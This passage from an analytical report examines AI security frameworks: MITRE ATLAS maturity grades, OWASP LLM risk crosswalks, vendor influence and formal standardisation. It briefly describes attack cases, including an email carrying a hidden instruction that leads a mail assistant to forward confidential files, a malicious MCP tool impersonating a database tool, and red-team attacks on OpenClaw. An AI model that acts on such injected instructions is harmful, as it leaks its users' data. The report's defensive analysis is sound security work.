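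MITRE's other documents suggest that a proposal should be realistic and new. Colter and colleagues selected case studies based on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, and a fact sheet from MITRE (2023) invites reports of "unique" attacks. These criteria do not specify how realistic an exercise must be, how many people review a proposal, or whether a company that proposes a technique may help judge it.

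The last question matters because the contributors are a fairly small group. Of the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank, ten had also taken part in the first phase. HiddenLayer, whose researchers carried out one of the four OpenClaw attacks, was also a first-phase partner. Other researchers can try to repeat a published attack, so this doesn't make HiddenLayer's finding less sound. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether a finding deserved its own entry, and whether MITRE turned down something more important. OWASP's vote has its own problems, but its rule for settling such questions is at least public.

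In February 2026, MITRE formed an independent advisory council for ATT&CK to support the programme's integrity and long-term future. ATLAS could use the same kind of outside check because it takes so much material from companies with products to sell.

### Feasible, Demonstrated, Realized

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a field called technique maturity, which records the level of evidence behind a technique's use. A technique is Feasible if someone has shown it works in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and Realized if a real attacker has used it in an incident.

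The table gives grade counts for the 95 entries numbered up to AML.T0053 in the July 2026 data, roughly the first half of the catalogue. Most agent techniques MITRE has added since 2025 have higher numbers, so the whole catalogue may have different proportions.

| Level | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Demonstrated | 13 | 23 | 36 |
| Feasible | 3 | 11 | 14 |
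| All | 41 | 54 | 95 |

By MITRE's grading, slightly more than half of these entries describe something that no real attacker is known to have done. Thirteen of the 45 Realized entries, including phishing and the use of stolen accounts, apply only to systems that MITRE labels "Enterprise". They belong in the catalogue because an attacker may need them to reach a model, but they are poor evidence that criminals attack models.

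MITRE grades prompt injection as a whole as Realized, and gives the same grade to direct injection, in which the attacker is the model's user. It grades indirect injection, the kind that threatens the mail assistant, as only Demonstrated. If that grade is right, MITRE knew of no incident by July 2026 in which a real attacker had used indirect injection. This would fit the low count in OWASP's incident data and lends some support to the idea that such attacks are still uncommon.

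But a low grade can also mean that MITRE hasn't matched an entry to a suitable incident. MITRE grades Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as Feasible, although the entry cites several reported frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE may be applying its definition strictly, since Realized requires an incident that targets an AI system and these fraudsters targeted people. Even so, someone who uses the website's maturity filter to see only Realized techniques would miss this type of fraud. The grade for indirect injection deserves similar caution.

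### What the growth measures

The 2021 and September 2025 figures below come from MITRE. The November figures come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, which took them from MITRE's changelog. The 2026 figures come from CyberDefenders, except for the number of mitigations, which comes from the training and certification body EC-Council.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
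|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

MITRE added 36 techniques to ATLAS in the four years to September 2025 and about 35 in the following eight months. It moved to monthly releases in 2026, so new entries now appear sooner.

Much of the growth in ATLAS has causes other than an increase in attacks on AI, and an obvious one is the number of contributors. Zenity's 14 entries made up one in eight of all the techniques and sub-techniques in the September 2025 release. Cunningham and Dotter credit Secure AI with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Attacks may also be multiplying, and one recent entry cites a poisoned tool that stole users' e-mails.

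Attention also affects which attacks enter the catalogue. The four OpenClaw case studies all concern one product over ten days, and they make up a sixth of the case studies that MITRE added between September and May.

MITRE also divides existing entries. Cost Harvesting, or running up a victim's bill for AI services, had been in the catalogue since 2021. In March 2026 MITRE gave it three sub-techniques: sending too many queries, sending unusually demanding ones, and tricking an agent into wasteful work. All three are graded Feasible, so MITRE added them without a known attack for any of them. MITRE cites OWASP's 2025 list among its sources for the demanding queries, so the two frameworks' agreement on this point is not fully independent.

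In the OpenClaw report, MITRE says it discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but then says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. If both statements are true, the seven must have been new to the catalogue but already known to attackers.

The grades give a rough idea of how much of the growth reflects real attacks. MITRE created ten of the 95 entries in 2026. Three are Realized, three are Demonstrated and four are Feasible. A better measure would leave out exercises and count incidents by the date they happened, alongside the number of organisations reporting them. If incidents rose much faster than that number, more reporting would be a less likely explanation for the rise.

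### Mitigations without grades

A company can use the maturity level to check whether criminals have used a technique, but not whether the recommended defence has ever stopped an attack. For prompt injection, MITRE's OpenClaw report lists two very different controls, guardrails and a restriction on using tools when the agent is handling untrusted data, with no indication of how well either works.

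Some mitigations entered the catalogue on the advice of project members. Colter and colleagues explain that Intel stressed the importance of logging access to AI models, and that the entry on guardrails drew on work by bodies such as the US standards agency NIST and FS-ISAC, a financial-sector group that was also a project partner. Advice from experienced organisations is useful but is weaker evidence than a test. Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS*, a consultancy's assessment, notes that a company still has to implement each control and verify it in its own system.

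MITRE could grade mitigations on the scale it already uses for attacks. The lowest level would mean that a defence had worked in the laboratory, the next that it had held up against a red team, and the highest that it had stopped a real attacker. Many entries might start with no grade, which would be useful to know.

### Who submits, and who doesn't

Case studies depend on someone choosing to make an attack public. Security companies often do, partly for marketing, but a victim may have little to gain. The catalogue is therefore likely to over-represent attacks that researchers can demonstrate, relative to those that companies would be embarrassed to admit.

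In September 2024, MITRE tried to reach the second group by opening a website where anyone can report an AI incident. It shares anonymised data from the site with trusted contributors. Colter and colleagues compare the scheme to systems that MITRE runs for software flaws and aviation safety. These confidential reports could help show whether public databases are missing prompt injections, but outsiders can't check because only the trusted contributors receive the data.

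Readers can also lose track of where the case studies came from. CyberDefenders tells its readers that they are "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", and Vectra AI calls them "real-world case studies". Both companies, in describing the catalogue to customers, leave out a qualification made by Colter and colleagues at MITRE, that some of the case studies are realistic exercises. CyberDefenders' own opening example, the attack on Microsoft's cloud model, was an exercise by Microsoft's staff.

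### No measure of frequency or harm

ATLAS counts each entry as one case study, regardless of the losses involved. ShadowRay is one case study. An attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, which caused losses of more than $77 million, is another, and so is a researcher's demonstration that caused no losses. The maturity level doesn't separate common attacks from rare ones either, since a single incident is enough for a rating of Realized.

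In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) criticise ATLAS, the OWASP list and the AI Incident Database for giving only partial views of AI threats. They argue that the field lacks a standard way to combine likelihood and impact into a score, which ordinary cybersecurity has long had. They propose their own scoring system, based on more than 1,200 incidents. It would help set priorities, but it would inherit the gaps in public incident records.

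MITRE's stated purpose for ATLAS reasonably answers much of this. Colter and colleagues say that ATLAS exists to raise awareness of fast-changing weaknesses in AI systems, and the 2023 fact sheet adds that it should support threat assessments and red teaming. A tester needs to know that an attack is possible and how it works, and one good demonstration can show both. The request for unique attacks also suits this purpose, although a collection that leaves out repeats can't show how often attacks happen. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which the project's community maintains, uses the framework in much this way to set out threats to the agent and to its marketplace for add-ons.

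MITRE's OpenClaw report treats maturity as a "proxy for real-world likelihood" and recommends concentrating on the techniques that appear most often in the four attacks. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". But researchers carried out all four attacks. Criminals may well choose the same techniques, especially after reading about them, but four demonstrations can't show which techniques criminals use most.

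## How guidance spreads through vendors, mappings and products

A company can follow OWASP's advice without opening an OWASP document. Its security team may work from a Cisco framework, look up a risk in a table that links OWASP's list to a standard the company already uses, or buy a product advertised as covering the list. The names of the risks usually stay the same, but the specific step OWASP recommended often changes or is left out. Several companies that sell these products also sponsor the OWASP project and help write its guidance.

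### From Google's framework to a coalition

Google released its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) two months before OWASP published version 1.0 of its LLM list, so Google can't have copied the original SAIF from the finished list. The two still overlap. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists data poisoning, prompt injection, stolen or altered models, and insecure model output among the risks SAIF covered by late 2025. Google could have revised SAIF after reading OWASP's list, and both groups had the same earlier research to draw on, so the overlap doesn't show who influenced whom.

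In July 2024 Google and 13 other companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cisco, founded the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) explain that SAIF was only a first step and that a framework needs other companies to put it into practice. CoSAI belongs to OASIS Open, a consortium that publishes open standards. CoSAI began with groups working on the software supply chain, investments for defenders, and governance. The governance group was to write a taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard. A group on AI agents followed in mid-2025.

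Zenity, the agent-security company whose techniques MITRE adopted, has since joined CoSAI. Zenity says that CoSAI has more than 45 sponsors, each with one vote on official documents whatever its level of sponsorship, and that developers can contribute without sponsoring. Advice from Google therefore has to win over some of Google's competitors, which should remove recommendations that suit only Google's systems. But the advice is published under the coalition's name, so a reader can't easily tell whether a recommendation reflects the experience of 45 companies or a proposal from one company that no other member objected to. At least two of the working groups keep public repositories, where a reader with enough time could sometimes find out.

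The Coalition for Secure AI also has a Risk Map, meant to provide "a common language" for AI security. Cisco helped found the coalition and supplies one of its two board chairs, but published its own taxonomy in December 2025.

### What Cisco borrowed and added

Cisco's taxonomy is laid out much like ATLAS. It sorts attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, while ATLAS uses tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. Some names also match. "Cost harvesting" appears in both, Cisco's "insecure output handling" is the name OWASP used in 2023, and its "system LLM prompt leakage" is close to an entry in OWASP's 2025 edition. Chang and colleagues discuss both frameworks openly, and the borrowing is not improper, but it means that Cisco's agreement with OWASP on these entries adds little independent evidence.

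Cisco added a lot of detail, listing 25 kinds of harmful content, 22 threats to the AI supply chain and 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. In one example, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's database tool but with higher priority, so agents that call the database connect to the attacker's tool instead.

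Excessive agency, which OWASP now ranks third, has no entry of its own in Cisco's taxonomy. The taxonomy describes what attackers do, such as exploiting a tool or abusing delegated authority, while excessive agency is a design choice that a developer makes. A team working only from Cisco's list would probably test whether an attacker can misuse the mail assistant's send function, but might never ask whether the assistant needs that function.

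Chang and colleagues also compare their Cisco framework with others on seven points, including content safety, supply chain and the use of tools by multiple agents. It gets a "yes" on all seven, and no other framework gets more than one. Cisco chose the points, and several restate its own design principles. The "no" for ATLAS on agents and tools is hard to defend, because three months earlier MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents through their tools.

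The paper criticises OWASP's list as hard to turn into controls. But Cisco's first release doesn't comprehensively match its objectives to controls either, although the MCP and supply-chain lists come with mitigations. Cisco's list describes the attacks in more detail than OWASP's but, for now, gives less advice on what to do about many of them.

### Crosswalks and the judgements behind them

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another. A bank that already reports against a NIST framework can use a crosswalk to see which of its existing controls relate to prompt injection, so it doesn't need to start a separate programme.

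SC Media reports that the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 maps its ten risks to nine external frameworks and taxonomies. Cyber Security News names eight, including ATLAS, two NIST documents, MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaws, and two of OWASP's own lists. On 1 September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project followed with a much larger table, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. Someone has to decide which controls match, if any, for each of the 1,275 pairs of vulnerability and framework.

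OpenCRE, another OWASP project, reduces this work by linking sections of different standards to shared topics. Matching 25 frameworks directly to one another would take 300 tables, but linking each one to a common hub takes only 25 sets of links. But two loosely related items can then look equivalent. Suppose one standard's section on removing unneeded tools from an agent and another's section on checking each user's identity both link to a topic called access control. Someone who follows the links could conclude that a company doing one has already done the other. According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, Rob van der Veer, one of OpenCRE's founders, also started the Exchange and works on the ISO and European standards. Links that look independent may therefore reflect the same person's judgement.

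There is no agreed set of correct mappings to check a crosswalk against. *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026) shows how much this matters in a small test. A language model sorted 20 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix into the categories of FAIR-CAM, which classifies controls by how they reduce risk. Voicu measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

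| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a human expert | kappa of 0.85 |
| Agreement with a route through published crosswalks | 7 of 11 controls, kappa of 0.46 |
| Telling apart near-identical controls with different functions | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Same answer after rewording a control | 79% |

The human expert and the published crosswalks gave noticeably different answers, so a company's results could depend on which it trusted. With only 11 controls, the model's true rate of agreement with the crosswalks could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. Voicu attributes the four mismatches to ambiguity in how the same control is interpreted across crosswalks, so the model wasn't necessarily wrong. Its results on the near-identical pairs are more worrying, because it often failed to distinguish controls that assess a threat from controls that resist it. A company that confuses the two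 may think it has blocked an attack when it is only watching for it.

### Excessive agency in four documents

OWASP defines excessive agency as giving an AI system more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Three other documents match controls or weaknesses to that heading: *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, an academic survey by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026); a table of security controls from the American research organisation RAND; and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025).

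| Document | What it places under excessive agency | What that would mean for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Too much functionality, permission or autonomy | Remove the send function, or have the user approve each message |
| Singh and colleagues | CWE-862 (missing authorisation) and CWE-306 (missing authentication) | Check that whoever asks to send mail is allowed to |
| RAND | Restrict access to the model's interface to authorised users | Let only employees use the assistant |
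| Australian Signals Directorate | Fine-grained permissions, and access to sensitive data by role | Limit what the assistant and its users can reach |

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward confidential files. RAND's control doesn't stop the attack, because the employee is an authorised user. An authorisation check may not stop it either, because the employee is allowed to send email and the assistant acts on the employee's behalf. The Australian controls could stop it if the company's fine-grained permissions prevent the assistant from sending email. Only OWASP's own advice directly addresses whether the assistant needs to be able to send email at all.

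Each match is reasonable on its own. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can type malicious instructions into the assistant, and RAND lists several other threats beside the same control. But a company that marks excessive agency as addressed because it has a login page has left out most of what OWASP meant by that risk.

Risk numbers cause a simpler kind of error. RAND cites "LLM08: Excessive Agency", which is the 2023 numbering. In the 2025 edition LLM08 meant vector and embedding weaknesses, and in the 2026 edition it means hidden context exposure. CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, still had an explainer on version 1.1 of the list online in 2026, with headings meant for copying into companies' risk registers. Cyber Security News's article on the 2026 edition lists unbounded consumption as LLM10, although the risk had moved up to sixth place. Cisco's report uses the code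 AITech-1.3 for multi-agent prompt injection in its main text and for goal manipulation in its appendix. A crosswalk that records the edition and full name of each entry avoids most of these errors.

### Products that advertise coverage

Vendors also map their products to the list. After the 2026 edition came out, Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, linked two of the list's entries, excessive agency and hidden context exposure, to Akamai's Firewall for AI, which screens prompts and responses between users and a model. For hidden context exposure, Meiri described a detector for attackers who probe an assistant to learn about its tools and permissions. The mapping was published before Akamai's customers had this detector, which they were to get "soon".

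A firewall of this kind may catch an attempt to misuse the mail assistant, but it doesn't remove the assistant's send function. The vendor can fairly claim that the product addresses excessive agency, even though the assistant still has a function it doesn't need.

A vendor can claim that its product covers prompt injection whether it blocks 50%, 95% or 99.9% of attempts, so buyers can't tell from the claim how often the product works. If a hypothetical guardrail blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and a 92% chance in 50. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from failures, which helps them, but repeated failures may also alert the company if someone is reading the logs.

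Test suites have a similar weakness. A suite covers all ten risks whether it has one test for each or a thousand. Passing it shows only that the system withstood those tests.

Some products turn the list into controls. LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI evaluation and governance tools, derives 40 controls from the ten risks in the 2025 edition. It says it refined them against what vendors implement, to reflect what is "practically enforceable". The controls make the list easier to use, because a buyer can check whether a vendor has each one. But refining them this way could leave out good advice that few vendors follow yet.

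OWASP's own volunteers have had trouble with product mappings. OWASP's Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free set of rules for web application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites. Its maintainers used to tag individual rules with the requirements of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. They removed the tags because a rigid mapping had become "impractical and potentially misleading", according to OWASP CRS's *How CRS contributes to PCI DSS compliance* (2025), and now describe how the rule set as a whole supports compliance.

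Their explanation also shows that protection depends heavily on configuration. The strictest level of the rule set blocked attacks exploiting Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, before the team had written a rule for it. But the strict rules also block legitimate traffic, and operators sometimes respond by switching off whole groups of them. Two companies can therefore install the same rule set, claim the same coverage and have very different protection. The same is probably true of guardrails for language models, whose thresholds customers can also loosen when users complain.

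### Researchers who adopt the list

Many academic researchers also take their categories from practitioners. Singh and colleagues call OWASP the de facto standard for web application security, and say they adopted its LLM risks "due to their industry-wide adoption, community-driven validation, and comprehensive coverage". The first reason is popularity. The second refers to the OWASP volunteers' own process. For the 2025 edition, which the researchers used, the volunteers held a vote but did not systematically count incidents.

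The list then shaped the rest of the study. Singh and colleagues matched each OWASP risk to entries in CWE and used the matches to choose search keywords and criteria for including papers. They also compared 11 earlier surveys by how fully each covered OWASP's ten categories. Such a search will find plenty of research on the ten risks and less on anything outside them, so its results can't confirm that OWASP picked the right ten. A vendor could still cite the survey as academic support for the list.

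Sharing OWASP's categories makes studies easier to compare, and a survey that borrows them can still add knowledge. Singh and colleagues found, for example, that misinformation has no direct equivalent in CWE, because it arises from how language models generate text rather than from a classical software flaw. This fits the suspicion that security practitioners rank misinformation low because they don't see it as a security problem. To test the list itself, a researcher would need to collect attacks first and group them without looking at OWASP's headings.

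### How an older list became a requirement

None of these channels obliges a company to do anything. OWASP's older list of web risks gained more force through PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, which applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Card companies enforce the standard through contracts, so a shop that wants to accept cards has little choice but to comply. According to Out-Law News, an earlier version of PCI DSS required companies to develop web applications using secure coding guidelines "such as" OWASP's. The list was only an example of acceptable guidance, but many companies and their advisers treated it as mandatory.

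*Performing Code Reviews to PCI Requirements*, by the security-testing firm NetSPI, used OWASP's 2010 list as its checklist and said the list included the PCI requirements. Training companies sold courses on the list. Security Journey's *Beyond the OWASP Top 10 for Companies Subject to PCI Compliance* says customers often ask what to teach developers after the OWASP course. Stanford University IT's *Software Development Secure Coding Guidelines and Training Policy* requires developers who work on card systems to take secure-coding training and submit a checklist every year. The PCI rule clearly spread knowledge of the list, though a completed checklist is better evidence that developers were trained than that their code is secure.

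Passing an audit didn't guarantee safety either. Out-Law News cites Hannaford Bros., an American supermarket chain that passed its PCI audit and then lost 4.2 million card numbers to attackers, which led to more than 2,000 cases of fraud. One breach can't show whether the rules reduced breaches overall. To find that out, someone would have to compare similar companies with and without the rules.

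PCI DSS also created demand for products. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) let companies meet one requirement by either reviewing their code or installing a web application firewall. The current version of PCI DSS, 4.0.1, requires both secure development practices and an automated tool that detects and blocks attacks on public websites, as OWASP CRS explains. If a future rule for LLM applications followed this pattern, guardrail vendors would gain a guaranteed market.

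The LLM list doesn't seem to have reached this stage. Former PCI assessor jcmunera writes in *AI in Payment Environments* that PCI DSS 4.x does not mention AI by name. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* offers only high-level principles to consider. A template from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority says that developers of critical systems must implement mitigations for OWASP's top ten for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, rather than its LLM list. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists OWASP's LLM material among its references, but the code it accompanies is voluntary.

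Until December 2025, Australia's government security manual recommended that developers of LLM applications mitigate the OWASP LLM Top 10. The Australian Signals Directorate then replaced that control with 11 more specific ones for AI applications. Some have headings that match OWASP's. Under "unbounded consumption", for example, the manual now recommends limiting the rate of queries and the resources a model can use, which developers can act on more easily than an instruction to mitigate ten risks. The new controls use some of OWASP's categories without naming OWASP, so anyone who measures the list's influence by counting citations will miss cases like this one.

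Some vendors suggest a stronger legal link. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* correctly says that OWASP's lists for LLMs and agents aren't compliance frameworks, but adds that both "map cleanly" into obligations under the EU AI Act. A mapping can help a company organise its evidence, but it doesn't give the company the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

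Private contracts are harder to assess. Zenity expects CoSAI's specifications to appear more often in companies' requests for proposals, the documents that set out what a supplier must offer, but Zenity would benefit if they did. A sample of recent AI contracts from large buyers would show whether buyers already use the LLM list this way, and whether they ask for specific controls or only for a statement that the supplier follows OWASP.

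### Who pays for OWASP's work

OWASP (2024) announced a sponsorship programme for its LLM project in November 2024, on the same day as the 2025 edition of the list. It said that the OWASP Foundation's support for the project was limited and that sponsors would help pay for research and education. Companies could sponsor at gold, silver or corporate level, with some packages for start-ups. OWASP told them that sponsorship would improve their reputation as thought leaders and give them insight into industry trends.

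All 11 of the first sponsors, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, HiddenLayer and Lakera, sold security products or services. In September 2026 OWASP added F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. BriefGlance's *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems* reports that larger companies have since bought several of the earlier sponsors. For example, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought Calypso AI before becoming a sponsor. BriefGlance treats the purchases as proof of the project's influence, but the buyers may simply have wanted the companies' products and staff.

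OWASP also helps buyers find products through its solutions guide, which matches commercial and open-source tools to the risks and mitigations in its lists. Scott Clinton, who co-founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the guide is driven by practitioners and "free of vendor bias". OWASP has since expanded an interactive directory of the same market. Buyers who know little about the field will find these resources useful, but vendors benefit from being listed, and some of them fund the project. Independent tests of the listed products would give buyers a better reason to trust a match.

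The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is a more direct case of a company's work becoming OWASP's. ACS defines hooks, which are points in an agent's software where another program can inspect or stop an action. A company could use a hook to stop the mail assistant from sending anything after it has read a message from outside. The same policy should still work if the company switches agent platforms, and ACS describes this portability as one of its aims.

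According to Business Wire, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, co-created ACS, and he and another Zenity employee were among its coordinators when it launched in May 2026. The announcement said that no single company owned or controlled the specification, which anyone may use under an open-source licence. By September its creators had donated it to OWASP. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* says that the company, a founding contributor, is adopting the standard across its own platform.

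An open standard of this kind can help customers by making it easier to leave a vendor. It may also favour the vendors that helped design it, because they know the specification well and can have compatible products ready early. Which effect is larger will depend on whether competing platforms adopt the hooks.

### Commercial influence and field data

Vendors have reason to shape the guidance, because their sales teams can cite a risk once OWASP has given it a name and a number. Zenity employees co-led OWASP's top ten for agentic applications and led the work on its first entry. Zenity's *The OWASP GenAI Security Project presents the Top 10 for Agentic Applications* offers customers a guide to mitigating those risks with the Zenity platform. Vendor involvement can distort a list even if everyone acts in good faith. People who spend their days on one problem tend to think it important, and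 more people work on problems that a product can solve than on problems that call for a simpler design.

The 2026 list's content is some evidence against vendor capture. Its main advice, to limit what a fooled model can reach, is bad for companies that sell only input filters. Removing a send function, for example, costs nothing and needs no vendor. Excessive agency's rise in the list does suit companies that sell controls for agents, but both the incident records and the vote supported its high rank, so commercial interest isn't needed to explain it.

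OWASP could check for vendor bias by publishing its votes broken down by type of employer. If vendor employees ranked the risks in much the same order as people from banks, hospitals and universities, there would be less reason to suspect bias. A large difference would be harder to interpret, since vendor employees might be biased or might know more.

Security vendors may well know more than other contributors, because they see attacks on hundreds of customers, while a bank, for example, sees attacks on its own systems. Meiri cites Akamai's research on more than 170 real AI assistants, some of which refused direct requests for sensitive information but still revealed details of their tools and limits. Zenity says that its records from customers' agents provide the "empirical foundation" for the design patterns CoSAI needs to write. Few volunteers could collect similar data, and a project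 that excluded vendors would lose much of the field's knowledge about agents in use.

Vendors mostly withhold the data behind their conclusions, so a committee can't check whether the sample was typical or whether the vendor left out attacks its product missed. Vendors could release counts without naming customers. Akamai, for instance, could report how many of the 170 assistants revealed their tools and how often this made a later attack succeed. OWASP could then weigh those figures against the vote on hidden context exposure.

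OWASP's own popularity figures can't fill this gap. The early downloads show that many people wanted to see the new edition, but the number of readers may be different, since people can download it twice or share a copy across a department. Membership has grown more than fivefold from the 5,500 reported in November 2024, if the project counted members the same way, but people can join on LinkedIn with one click, so membership is weak evidence that they use the list. A better measure would be to ask a random sample of downloaders, six months later, which controls they had changed because of the list.

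## How community guidance becomes a formal standard

Volunteers' advice can gain authority when it becomes part of a formal standard. National bodies vote for the text, and in Europe, following the standard may make it easier for a company to show that it complies with the law. The OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security, has supplied material for both ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft prEN 18282. But its volunteers don't require credit, and the European committee rewrote its draft after they first contributed, so it is hard to tell how much of their work remains.

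### From work item to published standard

OWASP advises that a mail assistant built only to summarize messages should use an extension that cannot send them. To become part of an ISO/IEC standard, that advice would have to go through several stages of drafting and voting. National standards bodies first vote on whether to take up the subject. They nominate experts to a working group, which writes the early drafts. The parent committee then circulates a committee draft for national bodies to comment on, sometimes more than once. At the enquiry stage, these bodies vote on a nearly complete text, and outsiders can send comments through them. A final draft usually goes to one more ballot, with only editorial changes allowed, before ISO and IEC publish the standard and sell copies.

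Someone can object at each stage. A national body might point out that some assistants need to send mail, and the group might settle on a sentence limiting an assistant's functions to those its task requires. More countries could vote for that version, but it no longer includes the instruction to remove the send function.

CEN and CENELEC, which are responsible for prEN 18282, follow similar steps. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith describes the enquiry on another draft standard for the AI Act, which covers quality management. Countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment. When a European Standard passes, the national members in 34 countries, including the UK and Türkiye, must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

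| Date | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Work begins | |
| May 2023 | | European Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
| February 2025 | | An early draft goes to the Commission and EU countries |
| April to July 2025 | Enquiry | |
| December 2025 | | Drafting team rewrites the text after a Commission review |
| March 2026 | Final draft stage | |
| May to July 2026 | | Public enquiry |
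| October 2026 | Publication | |
| January 2027 | | Planned publication |

### What the AI Exchange gave to ISO/IEC 27090

OWASP's *AI Exchange* has 383 pages on threats to all kinds of AI systems, not only LLMs. It groups threats by where they arise, such as in a model's input or during development, and describes controls for each. OWASP lists 83 contributors from 25 countries, including employees of IBM, Accenture and several security vendors. Anyone can propose an edit on GitHub, a site for sharing code and text, but they have to disclose any connection to a tool or article they cite. Volunteers can also apply to join a smaller group of authors, who work in a closed chat channel.

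OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* states the project's aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". The project's roadmap includes feeding its guide into ISO/IEC 27090 and the work on the AI Act. The volunteers release their text under CC0, a licence that lets anyone reuse it without naming the source. That suits a standards body, which sells its documents and may not want text with conditions attached. Readers of a standard may therefore be unable to tell that a paragraph came from the Exchange.

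OWASP's *Connect with us* says that Rob van der Veer, the Exchange's founder, belongs to the ISO/IEC 27090 working group and is also a co-editor or expert in the European one. He has been open about these roles, listing his work for ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and OWASP together in the opening slides of his talk *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (van der Veer, 2024). This shared authorship makes agreement between the documents less independent, but it also explains how a volunteer project reached two committees so early.

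The best evidence that OWASP contributed to the ISO standard is van der Veer's (2025) message to its board, *OWASP's role in standardization*, which reported success in "contributing the OWASP AI Exchange security framework to ISO/IEC 27090". On its website, the Exchange now says that it "shaped" the standard. Van der Veer is a reliable source on what he submitted, but he was also proposing a publicity campaign. Neither statement identifies a clause that came from OWASP.

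Other companies have made larger claims. Akto, a security vendor, writes that ISO/IEC 27090 includes 70 pages from the Exchange. The whole enquiry draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) was 46 pages long, so it can't have included 70 pages from the Exchange. OWASP may have submitted 70 pages that the working group then condensed, which would be a substantial contribution.

In July 2025 SANS, a security training organisation that was starting a partnership with the Exchange, announced that the Exchange's content "feeds straight into" ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Act (SANS, 2025). By then the ISO draft was in the last days of its enquiry, which closed in Germany on 9 July, and new material could enter only as a comment for the working group to accept or reject. Parliament and the Council had already passed the AI Act, so OWASP could contribute only to the standards that support it.

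Members of the ISO committee could measure the Exchange's contribution by comparing its dated versions on GitHub with the successive drafts of the standard. The comparison would show which passages appeared first in the Exchange, but also which ones the Exchange had taken from earlier research. Outsiders could use only the drafts that ISO put on sale and the published standard.

The published standard is much shorter than the Exchange. It covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion (input crafted to mislead a model), model theft, and prompt injection. ISO27001security reports that the standard also has a clause on how mitigations interact with each other and with the threats, and annexes that map attacks to assets and to stages of a system's life. The clause is a useful addition because frameworks that list controls threat by threat can easily miss these interactions.

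ISO27001security also finds gaps in the standard, which deals mainly with deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely leaves out insiders, bugs and design flaws. The standard's emphasis on detection may suggest that a control can work only after someone has noticed an attack, but passive controls don't depend on detection. For example, a mail assistant with no send function can't forward confidential files to an attacker, even if nobody detects the malicious message.

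The working group had about eight months to deal with the enquiry comments before ISO/IEC (2026) registered the final draft on 12 March 2026, and publication followed seven months later. MITRE's report on the OpenClaw attacks came out in February 2026, when the group had little time left to make substantive changes. Unless its general wording already applies, the standard cannot cover an attack that researchers first described that summer until the next edition.

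### OWASP's seat at the European committee

OWASP's part in both projects at first depended "completely" on van der Veer, a Dutch representative on the European working group, which also works with ISO on 27090. He described his role this way to the board in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (van der Veer, 2024). If he had changed jobs or fallen ill, OWASP would have lost its access.

In January 2024 OWASP applied to become an official liaison organisation, and the European countries approved the request after a six-week vote. OWASP pays about $700 a year for each working group it joins, which lets it read the group's documents, send contributions and attend meetings. Only the countries can vote on the standard. The fee is low for access to a text that may carry legal weight, though the volunteers' time is likely worth far more.

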